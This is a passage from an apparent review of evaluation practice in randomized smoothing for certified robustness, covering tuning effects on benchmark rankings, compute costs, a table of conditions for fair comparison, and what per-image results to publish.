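With four steps, the method's certified accuracy is within a point of CAT-RS's at every listed radius. With two, it beats both SmoothAdv and MACER at every radius. The published setting has the highest ACR but loses to both of them at r = 0, so choosing by ACR meant passing over a setting that beats them throughout. The older methods did not get a similar search over settings here, and retuned versions might close the gap again.

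A full study of this kind would take a lot of computing time. At the speeds Zhai and colleagues measured, 300 trials at one σ would take about 390 hours on one graphics card for one-copy Gaussian training and 24,900 hours, or nearly three years, for SmoothAdv with eight copies. Newer cards would shorten this. The search could also shorten certification by using fewer copies per image, except at large radii.

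### What a fair comparison requires

A fair comparison puts equal effort into tuning each method, then evaluates them all in the same way. Using identical settings would be unfair, because a noise search or loss weight that suits one method may ruin another's results.

| Keep equal | What can go wrong otherwise |
|---|---|
| Radii, chosen before seeing results | Each paper stresses the radii where its method leads |
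| Values of σ, and number of networks tried at each | More networks give more chances at the best entry |
| n, n0, α and the form of the confidence bound | A tie at n = 100,000 can become a six-point gap at n = 100 |
| Test images | An easier selection looks like a better method |
| Architecture, pretraining and extra data | A stronger classifier passes for better smoothing |
| Tuning budget, using images outside the test set | The new method gains from attention the baseline never got |
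| Number of seeds, and averaging over them | The best of several seeds competes with a single run |

Comparisons should report training time and certification time alongside the accuracies. If a method uses more noise copies in training, or several predictions per copy in certification, its advantage may come from the extra computation.

The most useful data to publish for each test image at each σ are the correct label, the guessed class and the number of the n noisy copies classified as the guessed class. For CIFAR-10, this is a table of 10,000 rows per σ. Another team can use it to calculate certified accuracy at any radius, the distribution of p_A, the ACR and the result for any α. They can also simulate a smaller n by drawing from the recorded counts, and run a paired test against another network.

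Researchers also have to publish the settings they tried and rejected, the images they used for tuning, the result for each seed, and the trained weights. Without the rejected settings, readers cannot judge how much selection raised the winning score.

*The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* comes close to this standard for certification. For its test on CIFAR-10.1, a set of 2,021 newer images, the protocol fixed the evaluation, the random streams and the statistical tests before the network processed any image. The supplement contains the code, a result for every image, and checksums so another team can confirm it has the same files. The run took 27 minutes on one graphics card.
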